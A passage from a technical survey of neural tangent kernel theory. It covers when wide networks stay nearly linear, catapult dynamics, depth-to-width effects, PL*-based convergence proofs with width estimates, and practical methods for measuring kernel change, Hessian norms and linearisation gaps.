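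Plenk and colleagues repeated the experiment on odd and even digits. With ordinary labels the kernel diverged, as before, but with $\beta = 0.01$ it stayed almost constant, even at a fairly low width. They also tried label smoothing, which makes the best logit finite by replacing the targets 1 and 0 with values such as 0.95 and 0.05 (the best logit is then $\log 19 \approx 2.9$). The kernel stabilized, but noticeably away from its starting value. Without a penalty, the width their theorem requires depends on how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum, and the smoothed loss can be quite flat.

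Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards $w_0$. This difference matters a great deal in the NTK parameterisation, where the starting weights are large. The weights in a 1,000 by 1,000 layer have a starting length of about 1,000, so shrinking them by 0.1% moves them a distance of about 1. The same percentage shrinkage moves the weights further in wider layers, by about 10 in a layer ten times as wide.

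We can estimate the effect on the kernel for a ReLU network with $L$ weight matrices and no constant offsets. If weight decay multiplies every weight by $c$, the output is multiplied by $c^L$, each slope by $c^{L-1}$ and the kernel by

$$c^{2(L-1)}.$$

Width does not appear in this formula. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, decay alone multiplies the weights by about 0.61 over 10,000 steps, which shrinks the kernel of a network with four weight matrices by 95%. In practice the kernel shrinks less, and by an amount that is harder to predict, because training on the loss also keeps the weights large enough to fit the data. But weight decay over a long run is still a good reason to doubt that a kernel stayed constant, however wide the network is.

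### Learning rates above the linear threshold

Unlike gradient flow, gradient descent takes steps of finite size $\eta$. For a linear model under squared loss, each step multiplies the error along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda_0$ is the largest eigenvalue at the start, the error shrinks along every eigenvector only when $\eta < 2/\lambda_0$. Above that threshold, the linear model diverges.

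A wide network may not. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) describes a "catapult" phase, in which the loss first rises and the weights then land in a region of lower curvature where training can converge. The smallest network that shows this has one hidden layer and no activation function:

$$f = \frac{1}{\sqrt m} \sum_{i=1}^m u_i v_i.$$

The input is 1, the target is 0, and training updates both sets of weights, $u$ and $v$. The kernel is the single number $\lambda = (\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2)/m$, which starts near 2. Each neuron links one $u_i$ to one $v_i$, so the Hessian norm is exactly $1/\sqrt m$ for all values of the weights.

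Substituting one gradient step on the loss $\tfrac12 f^2$ into these definitions gives the new values

$$f_{\text{new}} = f\Big(1 - \eta\lambda + \frac{\eta^2 f^2}{m}\Big), \qquad \lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda - \frac{\eta f^2}{m}\,(4 - \eta\lambda).$$

While $f$ is of order 1, the terms with $m$ in the denominator are negligible, and the network follows the linear rule. If $\eta\lambda$ lies between 2 and 4, the output flips sign and grows in magnitude at each step. Once the output reaches order $\sqrt m$, the neglected terms are of order 1 and, by the second equation, the kernel decreases. When $\eta\lambda$ has fallen below 2, the output shrinks again.

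For $m = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 1.5$ and a starting output of 1, the two equations give:

| Step | Output | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 3 | −8 | 2.00 |
| 5 | −30 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 52 | 1.80 |
| 7 | −57 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.26 |
| 13 | 2 | 0.16 |

The kernel shrinks by more than 90%, although the Hessian norm never exceeds 0.01. The bound on curvature is correct, but the weights move a distance of order $\sqrt m$, far outside any fixed ball. With a million neurons, the kernel would shrink only three or four steps later, since the output would first have to grow about ten times as large as it does here. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) gives the general rule that the catapult takes on the order of $\log m$ steps, and describes the change at $2/\lambda_0$ as sharper in wider networks.

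In this example the catapult phase ends at $4/\lambda_0$, beyond which both the output and the kernel grow. For ReLU networks, *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* conjectures a limit of about $12/\lambda_0$ and reports that this holds in many cases. Such a network can therefore train at learning rates up to about six times the largest at which its linear approximation can. Practitioners often choose the largest learning rate that works, which may well be too large for the linear approximation.

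The example equals its own second-order Taylor expansion, since $f$ is quadratic in the weights. For other activation functions, we can truncate the expansion after the quadratic term. *Quadratic models for understanding catapult dynamics of neural networks* (2022) analyses the resulting models. For a two-layer network with $d$ inputs, multiplying the quadratic model's gradient by its Hessian gives a vector only $\|x\|/\sqrt{md}$ times as long. One step therefore barely changes the gradient when the output is of order 1, but changes it substantially when the output is of order $\sqrt m$. This lets a quadratic model reproduce the fall of the kernel, whereas a linear model's kernel is constant.

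Most of this theory concerns squared loss. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) found a catapult phase under logistic and exponential loss in networks without activation functions, subject to conditions on how separable the two classes are. The loss could still reach its global minimum, which was flatter than in the lazy phase. In experiments, these networks generalised best in the catapult phase. The paper leaves the theory for nonlinear networks open.

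### Depth relative to width

Every finite-width bound so far treats depth as a constant. To see what happens when it is not, follow the length of a signal through a ReLU network with random weights. Each layer multiplies the squared length by a random factor. Suppose we scale the weights so that this factor averages 1. Its variance is then $5/m$, because it is an average over $m$ neurons, each with variance 5. After $L$ layers the average squared length is unchanged, but its standard deviation relative to that average is

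$$\sqrt{(1 + 5/m)^L - 1} \;\approx\; \sqrt{e^{5L/m} - 1}.$$

At width 1,000, the spread is 23% for 10 layers, 81% for 100 layers and about 1,200% for 1,000 layers. Doubling both depth and width leaves it almost unchanged, so the spread depends mainly on the ratio of depth to width, $L/m$.

The kernel is built from such lengths, so it fluctuates in a similar way. Hanin and Nica proved in 2019 that both the kernel's spread and its expected change at the first training step grow exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. So if depth and width go to infinity together, the kernel is random at initialization and changes during training, even though every in-degree goes to infinity. A large minimum in-degree guarantees linearity only if it is also large compared with the depth.

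St-Arnaud and colleagues avoid these fluctuations by making the network infinitely wide before increasing its depth. Their results cover fully connected ReLU networks without biases, trained by gradient flow on squared loss, with distinct inputs of length 1. They divide the kernel by its value when both inputs are the same. As the depth $L$ grows, this normalized kernel approaches $1/4$ for any two different inputs, with an error of order $1/L$.

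In that limit the network is exactly linear in its weights and nearly useless. A new input has the same kernel value, $1/4$, with all $n$ training examples. Substituting this into the formula for kernel regression gives

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) - \frac{1}{n+3} \sum_{i=1}^n r_i(0),$$

where $r_i(0)$ is the initial error on example $i$. Training shifts the prediction at every new input by the same amount, so the network has memorised its examples and learned nothing about how inputs differ.

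They propose increasing the depth only as the dataset grows. Two inputs remain distinguishable under the kernel as long as the depth is at most of order $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is their correlation at the second layer. That is about 10 layers for a correlation of 0.99 and 100 layers for 0.9999. With more data, a new input is more likely to have a close neighbour among the training examples, so the network can be deeper. If some training examples become arbitrarily close, the smallest kernel eigenvalue goes to zero, and training must also stop well before a time of order one over that eigenvalue.

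These conditions keep the predictions from growing without bound or becoming completely uniform, but they do not show that the predictions are good, because some of the theorem's error bounds grow in proportion to the number of examples.

### Depth in place of width

In the deep narrow networks described earlier, depth produces a constant kernel without large in-degrees. These networks have a small fixed width and use a special initialisation, which St-Arnaud and colleagues point out is far from the ones in common use.

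In *Depth-induced NTK*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied another design, a long chain of layers whose output sums the values of every $h$-th layer through fixed connections of equal weight. They let the number of these shortcuts, $K$, go to infinity. Their kernel differs from the usual one in that it includes only the layers with shortcuts and multiplies each gradient by that layer's weight matrix.

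The main theorem is that this kernel converges to a Gaussian distribution as $K$ grows. It requires an activation function with a bounded slope and weight matrices small enough that each layer shrinks differences between signals by at least a fixed factor. One step of the proof, about the dependence between distant layers, relies on a conjecture.

The shrinking condition is more restrictive than Tian and colleagues suggest. They describe it as compatible with standard Gaussian initialisations, but a square matrix of standard normal weights divided by $\sqrt m$ has norm about 2, which is too large when the activation function has a maximum slope of 1, as tanh and ReLU do. In a network that does meet the condition, the input signal shrinks quickly with depth. If each layer halves the signal, less than a millionth remains after 20 layers, and the deepest layers can contribute very little.

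Even with these assumptions, depth alone does not keep the kernel constant during training. The theorem on constancy also requires the width to go to infinity and to be at least of order $K^{2/a}$, where $K$ is the number of shortcuts and $a$ is some number between 0 and 1. The width must therefore grow faster than $K^2$.

To test this, Tian and colleagues trained networks with $K = 5$, 10 and 15 shortcuts for 20 epochs. The average kernel change fell from 0.019 to 0.009 and then to 0.004. However, they set the width to $K^2$, so it rose from 25 to 225. This is slightly less growth than the theorem requires, and because depth and width increased together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Under the usual $1/\sqrt m$ rule, the increase in width alone would predict a threefold fall in kernel change.

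Their other experiments are more informative about depth alone. They kept the width at 20 and used 25 shortcuts, one every two layers, on three standard image datasets. Before training, regression with the depth-induced kernel was less accurate than regression with the kernel of a wide, shallow network. After training, it was about as accurate on two of the datasets and clearly more accurate on CIFAR-10. The angles between images under the kernel also shifted during training. Because the kernel changed, about 50 layers did not make up for an in-degree of 20.

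## Use in neural tangent kernel proofs of convergence

Under squared loss, with small steps and no weight decay, we can prove before training that the weights of a wide enough network will stay in the ball where the network is nearly linear. The same proof shows that the training loss falls to zero exponentially fast. The proof depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training examples, which must be positive at the start and is often very small.

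### From the kernel to the loss

Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the weight gradients at the $n$ training inputs, so that $K = JJ^T$. The loss is $\mathcal L = \tfrac12 \|r\|^2$, where $r$ is the vector of residuals. By the chain rule its gradient is $J^T r$, and therefore

$$\|\nabla \mathcal L\|^2 = r^T K r \;\ge\; \lambda_{\min}(K)\, \|r\|^2 = 2\,\lambda_{\min}(K)\, \mathcal L.$$

If $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is at least some $\mu > 0$ everywhere in a region, then $\|\nabla \mathcal L\|^2 \ge 2\mu \mathcal L$ there. Liu, Zhu and Belkin called this the PL* condition in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020). PL stands for Polyak and Łojasiewicz, who studied a similar inequality in the 1960s. Their inequality uses the loss minus its minimum, which we usually don't know before training. PL* assumes the minimum is zero, which is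 reasonable for a network with enough weights to fit every example.

Under PL*, the gradient can vanish only where the loss is zero, so training cannot get stuck at a bad local minimum even if the loss is not convex. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, argues that convexity is unsuitable for analysing such networks even close to a solution. The minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, but the weights that fit the data usually form a curved surface.

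Gradient flow lowers the loss at the rate $\|\nabla \mathcal L\|^2$, which is at least $2\mu\mathcal L$, so the loss converges exponentially, with $\mathcal L(t) \le e^{-2\mu t} \mathcal L(0)$. For gradient descent with a small enough step size $\eta$, the loss after $t$ steps is at most $(1 - \eta\mu)^t$ times its starting value.

PL* also limits how far the weights move. Under gradient flow they move at speed $\|\nabla \mathcal L\|$, and

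$$\frac{d\sqrt{\mathcal L}}{dt} = -\frac{\|\nabla \mathcal L\|^2}{2\sqrt{\mathcal L}} \;\le\; -\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{2}}\; \|\nabla \mathcal L\|.$$

Since $\sqrt{\mathcal L}$ cannot fall below zero, integrating both sides shows that the whole path has length at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\mathcal L(0)}{\mu}} = \frac{\|r(0)\|}{\sqrt\mu}.$$

This length depends on the data and the starting errors, but not directly on the width. Proofs for gradient descent often use a larger radius, of order $1/\mu$, because they bound each step's length separately and add the bounds.

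### Staying in the ball

So far PL* is an assumption about a region. Small curvature supplies it. If the Hessian norm is at most $\varepsilon$ for every training input throughout a ball of radius $R$, each row of $J$ changes by at most $\varepsilon R$, and the whole matrix by at most $\sqrt n\, \varepsilon R$. The smallest singular value of $J$ is $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(K)}$, and it cannot change by more than $J$ does. Writing $\lambda_0$ for the smallest eigenvalue at the start, we get

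$$\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(K(w))} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\lambda_0} - \sqrt n\, \varepsilon R$$

everywhere in the ball. If $\sqrt n\, \varepsilon R$ is at most $0.29\sqrt{\lambda_0}$, the eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$, and PL* holds throughout the ball with $\mu = \lambda_0/2$.

The convergence argument looks circular. The loss converges because the eigenvalue stays positive, the eigenvalue stays positive because the weights stay in the ball, and the weights stay in the ball because the loss converges.

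A first-exit argument shows that the weights stay inside the ball where PL* holds. Let the ball have radius $R = \|r(0)\|/\sqrt\mu$, and suppose the weights first reach its boundary at time $T$. PL* holds until then, so the bound on path length applies up to $T$. The loss is still positive at $T$, so the distance travelled is strictly less than $R$. But a point on the boundary is exactly $R$ from the start, so no such $T$ exists. For gradient descent, induction over the steps replaces this argument.

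The data and the architecture determine $\lambda_0$, which determines $R$. We have to fix $R$ before choosing a width large enough to make the curvature small over the ball of radius $R$. This works if $\lambda_0$ does not shrink as the network widens.

### The smallest eigenvalue at the start

In their 2022 paper on general graphs, Zhu and colleagues bound the curvature for any number of training examples, but they bound the kernel's smallest eigenvalue at initialization for only one. With one example, the kernel matrix is the number $\|\nabla f\|^2$, which is positive whenever the gradient is nonzero. They prove that the gradient's expected norm, over Gaussian inputs and random initial weights, stays above a positive constant. They leave the eigenvalue bound for multiple examples to future work.

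Even for one example, only activation functions that are multiples of $z$ or $z^2$ satisfy the stated assumptions of both the eigenvalue bound and the curvature bound. The eigenvalue bound requires homogeneous functions, for which scaling the input by $a$ scales the output by a fixed power of $a$, and the curvature bound requires smooth ones. This excludes tanh, which is not homogeneous, and ReLU, which is not smooth. A bound on the average gradient length also doesn't guarantee a long gradient at the particular input and starting weights in use. These gaps are probably easy to repair, because the squared length of the gradient with respect to the output weights alone equals the average squared value of the neurons that feed the output.

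A positive $\lambda_{\min}$ is harder to guarantee with several training examples because their gradients must be linearly independent. The conditions for this are well understood for standard architectures. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) cites a recent result that the kernel matrix is positive definite if the inputs are all distinct and the activation function is continuous, differentiable almost everywhere and not a polynomial. Distinct inputs are enough only if the neurons have constant offsets. A tanh network without offsets gives opposite outputs at $x$ and $-x$, so the two gradients are parallel and $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero. Results for such networks therefore require that no two inputs be parallel.

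A proof of convergence at a known rate also needs a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) notes that many earlier papers assume or prove that this eigenvalue is positive without bounding it from below. The bounds in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) apply to deep ReLU networks, but they hold with high probability only if the number of input features grows like the logarithm of the number of examples. The 2024 paper gives bounds for arbitrary data on a sphere of any dimension.

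Two recent papers come closer to covering general graphs. *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (2025) proves that the kernel matrix is positive definite throughout gradient flow for almost all starting weights and data. The gradients can be linearly dependent only if certain determinants are zero. For piecewise polynomial activations, these determinants are piecewise polynomials in the weights and data, and they are zero only on a set of probability zero. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for every step of gradient descent. The kernel is a sum of contributions from separate groups of weights, none of which can lower the smallest eigenvalue, so the proof needs only one layer whose own contribution is positive definite.

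Both results cover many training examples, and neither requires a constant kernel. But an eigenvalue that is always positive may still shrink towards zero. If it fell as $e^{-t}$ and the error lay along its eigenvector, the loss would never drop below $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of its starting value. The graph theorem of Zhu and colleagues requires a lower bound on the eigenvalue at the starting weights that doesn't shrink with width. No such bound appears to have been published for arbitrary graphs with several examples.

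### How wide the network must be

Suppose that 16 training examples each start with an error of 1, so that $\|r\| = 4$, and that the smallest kernel eigenvalue is 0.05. If the model were exactly linear, training would move the weights by $-J^T K^{-1} r$. The squared distance is

$$r^T K^{-1} r \;\le\; \frac{\|r\|^2}{\lambda_{\min}} = \frac{16}{0.05} = 320,$$

so the radius can be as large as 17.9. It reaches that value when the whole error lies along the slowest eigenvector.

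For the two-layer tanh network with fixed output weights and inputs of length 1, the Hessian norm is at most $0.77/\sqrt m$. The Taylor remainder is then at most $\tfrac12 \times 0.77 \times 320/\sqrt m$, or about $123/\sqrt m$.

| Largest remainder allowed | Neurons needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 million |
| 0.01 | 150 million |
| 0.001 | 15 billion |

For a ball of radius 1, the last figure was only about 148,000.

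The convergence proof asks for something different, that the eigenvalue not fall by more than half. Substituting $\mu = \lambda_0/2$ and the Hessian bound into the conditions above gives

$$m \;\ge\; 14\, \frac{n\, \|r\|^2}{\lambda_0^2},$$

or about 1.4 million neurons for the same 16 examples. At that width the guaranteed remainder is still about 0.1 for a squared distance of 320, so we can prove convergence before we can prove that the network is very close to linear.

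More data makes this worse because the product $n\|r\|^2$ grows as $n^2$ if every error is about 1, and because adding an example cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue.

The formula also assumes gradient flow and an initial kernel that already has an eigenvalue of $\lambda_0$. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) covers gradient descent for physics-informed networks and requires a width of order $\|r\|^2/\lambda_0^3$, times other factors, including the largest kernel eigenvalue. It too tracks $J$ instead of $K$, which saves a factor of order $1/\lambda_0$.

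### A machine-checked theorem

Hao Zhu's computer-checked proof, mentioned earlier in connection with the choice of norm, covers this entire argument. It is written in Lean 4, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the definitions. In the proof, gradient flow on squared loss trains both layers of a two-layer network, while the hidden neurons' biases stay fixed. Each hidden neuron starts with a copy that has the opposite output weight, so the network initially outputs zero and the residual is $-y$. The activation function must be bounded, with a bounded slope that doesn't change too abruptly. Lean has also checked that tanh meets these conditions.

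The theorem says that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the starting weights, gradient flow exists, is unique, and satisfies

$$\|r(t)\|^2 \le \|y\|^2\, e^{-\lambda_0 t/2}.$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the expected kernel matrix. The exponent would be $2\lambda_0 t$ if the kernel equaled its expectation throughout training. The proof loses one factor of two because the random initial kernel differs from its expectation, and another because the kernel changes during training.

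Zhu assumes that $\lambda_0$ is positive and does not prove it in Lean for any particular distribution of weights. This assumption can fail. For example, if every hidden weight and offset in a tanh network started at zero, the kernel would be the matrix of inner products between inputs, which is singular whenever there are more examples than input features. For Gaussian weights and random inputs on a sphere, Zhu estimated $\lambda_0$ numerically at 0.048 to 0.066 for 16 examples with 8 features, and at 0.054 to 0.086 for 32 examples with 16 features.

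The theorem also assumes that the network is wide enough for two purposes:

| Purpose | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Initial kernel close to its expectation | $1.8$ to $2.7 \times 10^8$ | $3.9$ to $9.0 \times 10^8$ |
| Kernel drift small during training | $2.5$ to $5.4 \times 10^{15}$ | $1.0$ to $5.5 \times 10^{16}$ |

The second requirement is much larger than the first, so it determines how many neurons the network needs. Training on 16 examples would take $10^{15}$ neurons, which is impractical, and Zhu acknowledges that the result has limited practical use. A sharper estimate of the variance makes the first requirement 36 to 121 times smaller in Zhu's test cases, but this doesn't reduce the number of neurons needed.

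The theorem does show that the parts of the argument are consistent with each other. The version that Zhu first submitted for review assumed the bound on how far each neuron moves, which left the circular part of the argument unresolved. The current version derives the bound, using a first-exit argument like the one above.

Most of the $10^{15}$ comes from the method of proof. With the constants for tanh filled in, the second requirement is about $450{,}000\, n^3 \|y\|^2/\lambda_0^4$. The proof bounds the furthest that any single neuron could move, treats every neuron as if it moved that far, and assumes that all $n^2$ kernel entries change in the worst direction together. Measuring the total Euclidean movement instead avoids much of this overestimate. When both layers train, all of that movement could in principle occur in one output weight, which makes the Hessian bound larger than for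 fixed output weights. Even with this larger bound and a starting eigenvalue of only $\lambda_0/2$, an informal calculation using the Euclidean argument requires about 8 billion neurons for 16 examples with $\lambda_0 = 0.05$. This is still impractically wide, but it is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the machine-checked figure.

### Labels that avoid the slow directions

The rate $e^{-2\lambda_{\min} t}$ is also pessimistic because it describes a network whose entire error lies along the slowest eigenvector, which seldom happens with real labels.

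Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, measured how the labels and residuals of CIFAR-10 images divide among the kernel's eigenvectors, for a five-layer convolutional network and a five-layer fully connected one. Leaving aside the top few eigenvalues, they found

$$(v_i^T y)^2 \propto \lambda_i^2, \qquad (v_i^T r)^2 \propto \lambda_i,$$

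where $v_i$ is the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Both patterns persisted throughout training.

An example with two similar inputs shows why the labels behave this way. Let the angle between the inputs be $\theta$, and scale the kernel so that its diagonal entries are 1. The slow eigenvector is $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, and for a network of depth $L$ its eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ is about $L\theta/2\pi$. The labels' squared component along it is $(y_1 - y_2)^2/2$. If similar inputs have similar labels, $y_1 - y_2$ is at most of order $\theta$, so the squared component is at most of order $\theta^2$, or $\lambda_{\min}^2$. The network learns the difference between the two labels slowly, but this leaves little error because the difference is small.

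For example, if a kernel has eigenvalues 1 and 0.001, and the squared residual components are in the same proportion, then by time 5 under gradient flow the fast component has almost vanished and the loss has fallen to about a thousandth of its initial value. The usual bound guarantees only a 1% reduction by then, and doesn't guarantee a thousandfold reduction until about time 3,450.

Marreddy and Liu prove that if the residual pattern holds at the start, the loss under gradient descent stays within constant factors, plus a small error, of

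$$\mathrm{tr}\big[(I - \eta K)^{2t} K\big] = \sum_i (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^{2t} \lambda_i.$$

For a convolutional network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the usual bound was almost flat while the loss fell quickly, but the new bound followed the loss closely.

The explanation is less complete than the fit suggests. The argument about similar inputs gives only an upper bound on the labels' slow components, and equal labels would make the component in the example exactly zero. The convergence theorem relies on an empirical finding, the pattern in the residuals, and requires it to hold for every eigenvalue, although the measurements show that it fails for the top few.

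The theorem improves the rate but not the width, which must still be at least of order

$$\frac{n\, R^{6L+2}}{\lambda_{\min}^2\, \epsilon^2},$$

where $L$ is now the number of hidden layers, $\epsilon$ is the error allowed in the loss and $R$ is proportional to $1/\lambda_{\min}$. With one hidden layer, this grows as $\lambda_{\min}^{-10}$. An eigenvalue of 0.05 alone contributes a factor of about $10^{13}$.

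Alignment should reduce the width as well, because it shortens the path. If $(v_i^T r)^2 = c\lambda_i$ for every $i$, the squared movement in the linear model is

$$r^T K^{-1} r = \sum_i \frac{(v_i^T r)^2}{\lambda_i} = cn = \frac{\|r\|^2}{\bar\lambda},$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average eigenvalue. So the average eigenvalue replaces the smallest. For the 16 examples and the tanh network with fixed output weights, $\bar\lambda$ is about 0.46, and the squared movement falls from 320 to about 35. Keeping the remainder below 0.01 then takes about 1.8 million neurons instead of 150 million. This is a calculation for the linear model, and turning it into a theorem would require showing that the real network's residuals stay aligned while its kernel drifts.

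### Convergence without linearity

PL* requires the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to stay away from zero. One way to ensure this is to keep the kernel nearly constant, a method Belkin describes as powerful but somewhat crude. PL* can also hold when the kernel changes a great deal, as long as the kernel never becomes close to singular.

Liu and colleagues showed this in 2020 for the nonlinear outputs $\phi(f)$ discussed earlier, provided that the slope of $\phi$ is at least $\rho > 0$ in absolute value everywhere. The kernel matrix of $\phi(f)$ is $DKD$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the slopes $\phi'(f_i)$. For any vector $u$ of length 1,

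$$u^T D K D\, u \;\ge\; \lambda_{\min}(K)\, \|Du\|^2 \;\ge\; \rho^2\, \lambda_{\min}(K).$$

The smallest eigenvalue therefore shrinks by at most a factor of $\rho^2$. They proved that, for a wide enough network and a small enough step, gradient descent on the squared loss satisfies

$$\mathcal L(w_t) \le (1 - \eta\mu\rho^2)^t\, \mathcal L(w_0).$$

For instance, $\phi(z) = z + \tfrac12 \sin z$ has a slope between 0.5 and 1.5. If training moves $f$ from 0 to $\pi$, the diagonal kernel entry falls by a factor of nine at any width. The loss still converges exponentially, but the guaranteed rate is a quarter of the rate for $f$ itself.

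Tanh does not qualify as $\phi$ because its slope tends to zero. The swish function that Liu and colleagues apply to the output in their experiments does not qualify either, because its slope is zero near $z = -12.8$. But the proof uses the slope only at values of $z$ reached during training. The slope of that swish function stays between 0.5 and 0.6 for $z$ between 0 and 2, so a network whose $z$ remains in this range converges just as reliably.

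Belkin generalises the idea to a well-conditioned model with smooth, non-degenerate transformations applied to its weights, its outputs or both. Each of these is still a nearly linear model inside a known transformation. The catapult phase is a larger departure, since no fixed transformation accounts for how the kernel shrinks during it.

A proof that uses only PL* does not provide a formula for the trained network's predictions. It guarantees that training reaches a set of weights that fits the examples and lies within a known distance of the initial weights. Many sets may meet both conditions, and they can produce different predictions for new inputs. If the kernel is nearly constant, we can also calculate which set gradient descent will find.

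## How to measure linearity in a trained network

The theorems show how curvature scales with width, but their constants are far too large to establish whether a particular network is nearly linear, so we have to measure it. Three quantities are useful: the change in the kernel during training, the norm of the model Hessian, and the gap between the network's outputs and those of its linear approximation.

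All three measurements use the same setup. The output is the logits, not the probabilities, because the softmax adds curvature of its own. Dropout and any other sources of randomness are switched off. The probe inputs are fixed and include some that are not in the training data. The weights are saved at the start and at many points during training.

### Relative kernel change

At each saved point, compute the gradient of every output at every probe input, and take all the inner products to get the matrix $K_t$. Then report

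$$\max_t \frac{\|K_t - K_0\|}{\|K_0\|},$$

where the norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

With 100 inputs, 10 outputs and 10 million weights, this takes 1,000 gradients per saved point, or 40 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. The kernel is a sum over layers, so we can process one layer at a time instead of storing all the gradients at once. The computation is fairly quick when few weights are trained. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, computed kernels on 32 examples for 36,800 weights of a small language model. This took 33 seconds on a dataset where fine-tuning took 187 seconds, and 245 seconds on one where fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

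A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, so computing the full kernel takes a lot of computation. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead take a single gradient of the sum of all the outputs. This is accurate if the gradients of different outputs are nearly perpendicular, and they measured similarities below 0.02. But with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 128,000 cross terms for every term we want, so even an average similarity of 0.00001 would make the cross terms add up to more than the kernel itself. The method therefore relies on positive and negative cross terms cancelling. Wang and colleagues use it to rank training examples, which tolerates more error than measuring a small change does.

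The most common mistake is to replace the relative change with the cosine similarity between $K_t$ and $K_0$. Cosine similarity ignores scale. In the catapult example, the kernel was a single positive number that fell by more than 90%, and its cosine similarity with its starting value was exactly 1 throughout. Even when the scale stays the same, a high cosine means less than it seems to. If the cosine is $c$, the relative change is at least $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$:

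| Cosine similarity | Relative change, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.98 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 31% |
| 0.92 | 39% |

The cosine similarity between the kernels before and after training can also stay high when every eigenvector except the dominant one changes. Suppose a kernel has one eigenvalue of 1 and five of 0.1. If training left the eigenvalues and the first eigenvector unchanged but replaced the other five eigenvectors with directions orthogonal to all the original ones, the cosine would still be 0.95.

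### The largest curvature

The model Hessian $H$ of a network with 10 million weights has 100 trillion entries, too many to write down. But we can multiply it by a vector $u$ without forming it. The product $\nabla f(w)^T u$ is a single number, and differentiating it with respect to the weights gives $Hu$. This takes a few times as much computation as one gradient.

Power iteration then finds the spectral norm. It starts from a random $u$ of length 1, computes $Hu$, records its length, and rescales it to length 1 to get the next $u$, repeating until the length stops growing. Every recorded length is a lower bound on $\|H\|$. A few dozen rounds are often enough to find the norm for one output at one input and one setting of the weights.

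Several things can go wrong:

- Many programs record $u^T H u$ instead of the length of $Hu$. This fails when $H$ has positive and negative eigenvalues of equal size, as it does for the two-layer network without activation functions, $f = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_i u_i v_i$. There $Hu$ has length exactly $1/\sqrt m$ for every $u$, while $u^T H u$ is close to zero for a random one, and further rounds don't help.
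- Standard software often computes the Hessian of the loss. For squared loss that matrix contains $\nabla f \nabla f^T$, whose norm stays at about 0.46 in the tanh network however wide it is.
- With ReLU, the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. For a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, the method returns zero at almost every weight setting, although the network is not linear.
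- A small Hessian at the starting weights says nothing about the rest of the ball. The measurement has to be repeated at the trained weights and at points in between, and even then it can only find large curvature, never rule it out.

The Hessian norm also means little on its own, because it depends on the scale of the output. It is better to report $\|H\|\,d / \|\nabla f\|$, where $d$ is the distance that training moved the weights. This ratio estimates how much the gradient could have changed relative to its own length. One more Hessian-vector product gives $\tfrac12 \Delta^T H \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the weights. This is the second-order effect along the direction that training took, and it is usually much smaller than the worst case.

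### Training the linear model alongside

The most direct test is to train the first-order approximation, $f^{\text{lin}}$, as a separate model, as Lee and colleagues did. Its only trainable parameters are the changes in the weights, $\omega$, which start at zero. The linear model is trained with the same loss, learning rate and order of examples as the real network, and their outputs are compared during training. Software can compute $\nabla f_0(x)^T \omega$ without storing the gradient, so training the linear model takes perhaps two or three times as much compute as training the network.

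For squared loss on a small dataset there is no need to train it at all. Under gradient flow its output at time $t$ is

$$f^{\text{lin}}_t(x) = f_0(x) - K_0(x, X)\, K_0^{-1} \big(I - e^{-K_0 t}\big)\, r(0),$$

which needs only the starting kernel and the starting outputs.

The comparison should use outputs on held-out inputs, since two models can have the same accuracy and disagree on many individual cases. It should also divide the gap by how far the network's own outputs have moved:

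$$\frac{\|f_t - f^{\text{lin}}_t\|}{\|f_t - f_0\|}.$$

Without the denominator, a network that has barely trained would easily pass a test for linearity. A ratio near 1 means that the linear model predicts the trained network's outputs no better than the untrained network does.

A version that uses less compute skips the second training run and evaluates $f^{\text{lin}}$ at the real network's trained weights. This measures the Taylor remainder at that one point, but it does not show that training the linear model would have led there. In the catapult phase, for instance, the real network converges and this test returns a finite number, but a linear model trained at the same learning rate diverges.

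### Why one width is not enough

Measuring the kernel change at a single width does not show whether it shrinks as the network widens. Suppose the change is 10% in a network whose wide layers have $m = 10{,}000$ neurons each. This could be an ordinary wide network, whose kernel change is $10/\sqrt m$, or a network with a narrow layer, whose kernel change is 10% at every width. Measuring again at $m = 40{,}000$ distinguishes the two, because the change falls to 5% in the first case and stays at 10% in the second.

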